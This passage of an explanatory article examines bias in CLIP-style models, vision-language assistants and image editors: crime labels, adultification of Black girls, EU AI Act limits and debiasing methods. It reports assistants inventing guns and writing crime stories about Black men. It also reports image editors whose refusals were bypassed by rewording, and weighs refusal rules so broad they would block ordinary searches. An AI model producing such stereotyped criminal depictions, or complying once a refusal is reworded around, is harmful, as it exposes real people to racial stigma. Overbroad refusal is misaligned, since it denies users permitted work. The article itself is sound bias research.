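Hundt and colleagues also describe how a robot could harm children without labelling them. A child might ask a toy robot for the "doctor" doll, and if the robot seldom picks the doll of a Black woman, the child may learn the stereotype. The researchers found five robotics papers that used CLIP, and only one mentioned possible bias, in an appendix.

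### Assistants that describe pictures

Many chat assistants process pictures with a CLIP-style encoder. In *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024) tested four of them (LLaVA, mPLUG-Owl, InstructBLIP and miniGPT-4). They generated sets of four nearly identical pictures, one each of a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman in the same situation. Ten of the situations could look criminal or innocent. For example, a person opening a window might be a burglar or the owner of the house.

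The researchers found no significant difference between Black and white people when they asked the assistants to choose between the two readings. They then asked for descriptions and stories about the same pictures, and found differences in three of the ten situations. For a person in an orange prison jumpsuit, all four assistants associated the Black man with crime or prison. Three did so for the white man and none for the white woman. One assistant described her as a hard worker who felt confident in her orange suit. For some pictures of Black people, mPLUG-Owl also mentioned guns that weren't there.

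The pattern wasn't uniform. In the ski mask images, miniGPT-4 described only the white man as a criminal. The forced-choice test used ten situations and 60 answers per racial group for each assistant, so it could have missed a modest difference.

Fraser and Kiritchenko's study found stereotyped text about invented people. It didn't document harm to a real person, and it didn't vary age. They couldn't tell whether the stereotypes came from the image encoder, the language model or the training that joined them. Multiple-choice questions aren't enough to audit how an assistant treats images of teenagers, because it could pass that test and still write a story in which a boy at a window is a burglar.

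### Making a face look "criminal"

Image editors raise a different problem, because they can make a face look criminal on request. Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh studied this in *Physiognomy Revisited* (October 2026), named after the discredited practice of reading character from the face. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini to edit AI-generated faces so that the person looked Hispanic, Asian, Black or White, and looked as if they did or didn't have a criminal record.

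With the first prompt, the edited "criminals" came with mugshot-style backgrounds, police booking placards and identifying text. An image classifier could tell OpenAI's "criminal" pictures from its "innocent" ones with 97% accuracy, but it may only have been spotting the props. The researchers therefore told the models not to add text, signs or police-photo styling. They also tried a second prompt, which asked for a character in a thriller who turns out to be innocent or to have a record:

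| Prompt | OpenAI (%) | Gemini (%) | Qwen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal record, props allowed | 97 | 83 | 54 |
| Criminal record, props forbidden | 86 | 77 | Not reported |
| Character in a thriller | 87 | 71 | 61 |

Guessing would score 50%. Qwen, a model with downloadable weights, produced "criminal" and "innocent" faces that the classifier could barely tell apart. The figures are imprecise, with margins of error of around 10 percentage points in several cases, but OpenAI's model and Gemini clearly changed something besides the props.

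It isn't clear what Datta and colleagues changed. In a parallel experiment on sexual orientation, they cropped the pictures to the face and checked the effect of facial expression. They don't report the same checks for criminality, so clothing, lighting or a scowl could account for much of the difference.

With the first prompt, OpenAI's model refused 79.3% of requests to make someone look like a Black person with a criminal record, compared with 17.3% of requests for a Black person without one. It refused the criminal-record version more often for every race, but the gap was largest for Black people. With the two later prompts, both companies' models complied more than 97% of the time, so the refusals gave little protection against a reworded request.

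The mugshot props fit the idea that image models associate "criminal" with the look of police photographs more than with any kind of face. But these editors are different systems from CLIP, and the researchers didn't vary age. A useful follow-up would be to check whether the editors make a person look older or younger when they add a criminal record.

### Who gets treated as a child?

The "child" label only protects young people whom the model recognises as children, and it may not recognise all children equally well. Adultification bias is the tendency to see Black children, especially girls, as older and less innocent than White children of the same age. *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* (Castleman and Korolova, 2025) tested for this bias in text and image generators.

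Researchers asked language models to invent profiles for two girls whose names suggested different races, then assign each girl one of two outcomes. In a school scenario, the outcomes were suspension and detention, the milder punishment. GPT-4o assigned suspension to Black girls 16 percentage points more often than to White girls, and Llama 3.1 70B did so 14 points more often. If one girl in each pair was suspended, the 16-point gap means GPT-4o suspended the Black girl 58% of the time.

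The models showed no significant racial gap when they had to decide which girl had committed an offence and which had been falsely accused. The differences between Black and White girls ranged from −5 to +8 points. In their own summary for Princeton CITP, the researchers describe the models as depicting Black girls as "more culpable", but this test doesn't support that. The evidence is for harsher punishment. Castleman and Korolova suggest that developers may have worked harder to remove racial bias from answers to questions about crime.

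For pictures, they asked four generators for Black and White girls aged 10, 14 and 18, and had people estimate the ages of the results. These are the differences in estimated age, where a positive number means that the Black girls looked older:

| Age in the prompt | Meta (years) | Playground (years) | Stable Diffusion (years) | FLUX (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.4 | +0.2 | −1.2 | −0.4 |
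| 14 | +1.2 | +0.8 | −0.5 | −2.7 |
| 18 | +2.2 | +3.5 | +2.5 | −0.5 |

The largest reliable differences are at age 18. Among the younger girls, only two differences were significant at the usual 5% level, and they went in opposite directions. Meta's model made Black 14-year-olds look older, and Stable Diffusion made Black 10-year-olds look younger. The study is therefore better evidence of bias about young women than about children.

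None of this measures how CLIP classifies a face. But if CLIP had the same bias, it would match fewer Black teenagers with "child", and adding that label would protect fewer of them from the crime labels. OpenAI published no results that would show whether this happens.

### What EU law bans

Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) prohibits placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime, if it does so "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on their personality traits and characteristics. According to Mondaq's *Prohibited AI Practices*, the ban exempts systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

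The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *EU AI Act Prohibited Practices*, and fines can reach €35 million, or more for the largest companies. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* treat the ban's two conditions separately. The system must assess or predict the risk of a crime, and it must do so solely from profiling or personal traits.

A police force that used CLIP to predict from faces alone who will offend would very probably meet both conditions. Most of the other uses are less clear:

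- A photo app that files a teenager's portrait under "criminal" insults the teenager, but it makes no prediction. The ban probably doesn't cover it.
- A shop camera that marks visitors as "suspicious person" comes closer to a risk assessment. However, the ban covers private companies only in certain cases, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* examines separately.
- A detective who searches footage of a known robbery for "a boy in a red jacket" starts from verifiable facts about a crime, so the exception would probably apply.
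- OpenAI published CLIP as a general model, not for predicting crime, so publishing it probably doesn't break the ban.

Because of the word "solely", the ban might also not cover a police tool that combined a face score with, say, a person's previous arrests. Such a tool would probably count as a high-risk system instead, with obligations such as risk management and human oversight. But amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*.

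Another part of Article 5 bans systems that use biometric data to infer certain sensitive traits. Taylor Wessing's *Prohibited AI Practices* (2023), written while the Act was still a draft, lists race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life and sexual orientation, but not age or criminality. A company that deployed OpenAI's 2021 label set in Europe might therefore face more legal risk from race labels such as "Black man" than from crime labels such as "thief".

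### Better labels, or no crime labels at all

Developers can make a model assign crime labels to people less often by including a label that fits each group among the options, as OpenAI did when it added "child". This is free and doesn't require access to the model, but it works less well for teenagers than for small children and doesn't help with searches.

Removing the crime labels is more reliable. Hundt and colleagues argue that developers shouldn't build systems that judge character from appearance, and suggest that existing systems could refuse commands to do so. For portraits, refusing would barely reduce accuracy, because a face can't show that someone is a thief.

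It is hard to decide which searches to refuse. A filter for "criminal" and "thief" would miss "gang member" and "someone who is up to no good". Hundt and colleagues' definition is much broader and includes "doctor" and "good person", since a portrait doesn't show those either. A product that followed it strictly would refuse many ordinary searches for people. A newspaper archivist also has good reasons to search for "burglar", such as finding film stills or court reports.

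A sensible compromise is to block searches that use words about crime and character when the pictures show real people in a live camera feed or a private photo collection, but to allow those searches in an archive of published material. The filter should check the query before the model scores any picture, so that its decision can't depend on the race or age of the person shown. An image editor's refusals can, because it receives the request and the picture together. Filtering works only in a finished product, since anyone who downloads CLIP can run it without a filter.

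### Three ways to change the text side

Other methods keep the crime labels and try to make them match all groups equally. Al Sahili and colleagues tested three methods that change how the model handles phrases without changing the image encoder.

Bias Prompts removes the parts of a phrase's embedding that point towards a gender or race:

1. Embed phrases that name the groups, such as "male" and "female", and put the embeddings side by side as the columns of a matrix $A$.
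2. Compute the projection $P_0 = I - A(A^{\top}A)^{-1}A^{\top}$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Multiplying an embedding by $P_0$ deletes everything in it that lies along the group directions.
3. Adjust the projection so that pairs such as "male doctor" and "female doctor" end up close together.
4. Apply it to every label before comparing the labels with pictures.

The projection replaces a label's embedding $z$ with $z - (z \cdot a)\,a$, where $a$ is a single group direction of length 1. If the embedding of "criminal" has a component towards "male", this subtracts it. The method needs no training and no labelled pictures.

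Prompt Array instead learns its correction as a few adjustable tokens, which work like invented words, placed in front of a sensitive phrase. A second network, the adversary, predicts each person's gender or race from the similarity scores alone. Training adjusts the tokens until the adversary predicts poorly, while another part of the loss keeps pictures matched with their proper captions. Al Sahili and colleagues trained the tokens on 90,000 FairFace images and the same number from LAION.

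SANER changes phrases that don't mention a group. During training, it replaces words such as "woman" with "person" and passes the neutral phrase through a small extra layer. Training adjusts this layer until its output is equally similar to the "female" and "male" versions of the phrase, while keeping the rest of the phrase's meaning. If a user asks for "a woman", SANER doesn't change the phrase.

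### Less skew but more crime labels

On FairFace, Bias Prompts nearly eliminated the measured gender skew of crime labels in OpenAI's ViT-B/32, cutting it from 1.19 to 0.11. But the share of all faces that got a crime label rose from 8% to 28%.

Both can be true because skew compares two groups' rates and ignores how high the rates are. Al Sahili and colleagues don't publish the rates for men and women, but one can work them out approximately. If the groups are the same size, the higher rate is $p_H$ and the lower one $p_L$, then

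$$p_H = (1+S)\,p_L, \qquad \frac{p_H + p_L}{2} = h$$

where $S$ is the skew and $h$ is the share of all faces with a crime label. This gives:

| | Higher-rate gender (%) | Lower-rate gender (%) | Skew | All faces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Bias Prompts | 11.0 | 5.0 | 1.19 | 8 |
| After Bias Prompts | 29.7 | 26.7 | 0.11 | 28 |

The method made the two rates similar by raising both, and the lower rate rose about fivefold. Among the 10,954 faces in the test, the number with a crime label rose from about 880 to about 3,090. If teenagers' rate rose in line with everyone else's, about 330 of the 1,181 teenagers would have got a crime label, compared with about 95 before.

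The likely cause is the label list. It included 14 harmless labels, such as "a photo of a white man", which match a face mainly through gender and race. Bias Prompts removes information about gender and race, so these labels probably became worse matches, while the match with "criminal" weakened much less. The method would then have recreated the problem of OpenAI's original test, in which many faces had no good label. Al Sahili and colleagues don't test this explanation.

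The increase was not a quirk of one model. Bias Prompts raised the crime-label rate in all 12 combinations of model and photographs. A count of the published results for all three methods gives:

| Method | Combinations tested | Gender skew fell | Race skew fell | Change in crime-label rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias Prompts | 12 | 9 | 3 | +3 to +20 |
| Prompt Array | 8 | 5 | 2 | −2 to +0.3 |
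| SANER | 8 | 4 | 5 | −2 to +4 |

Bias Prompts usually reduced gender skew and increased race skew. It did the reverse with OpenAI's ViT-L/14 on FairFace, the case closest to the 2021 test, where gender skew rose from 0.23 to 1.09 and race skew fell from 5.28 to 0.98. Prompt Array lowered the crime-label rate slightly on the PATA photographs and hardly changed it on FairFace. The paper recommends Prompt Array for reducing racial skew, but in its table the method increased the racial skew of crime labels in six of eight cases.

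Some of the changes behind these counts are tiny, and several figures for other labels are identical across models, which suggests copying errors. The researchers also didn't test Prompt Array and SANER on OpenAI's CLIP because they treated its weights as closed, although OpenAI has published them. The counts are good enough to show that none of the methods is dependable, but not good enough to rank the methods.

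### Would they work for teenagers?

Nobody seems to have tested any of these methods on age and crime together. Al Sahili and colleagues looked only at gender and race. In the closest experiment, which didn't cover crime, switching off attention heads associated with age barely changed age bias in occupation labels.

Adapting Bias Prompts to age could backfire. The projection would remove the directions for "child", "teenager" and "adult" from every label, including "child". The "child" label, which had kept most images of children out of the crime categories, would then match them less well. SANER should avoid this problem because it doesn't alter phrases that name a group. Prompt Array would be easy to adapt because FairFace already includes age bands that an adversary could learn from.

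A test would need to report the crime-label rate for teenagers as well as the gap between teenagers and adults. A change that made the model label 28% of both groups as criminals would close the gap but leave teenagers worse off than before.
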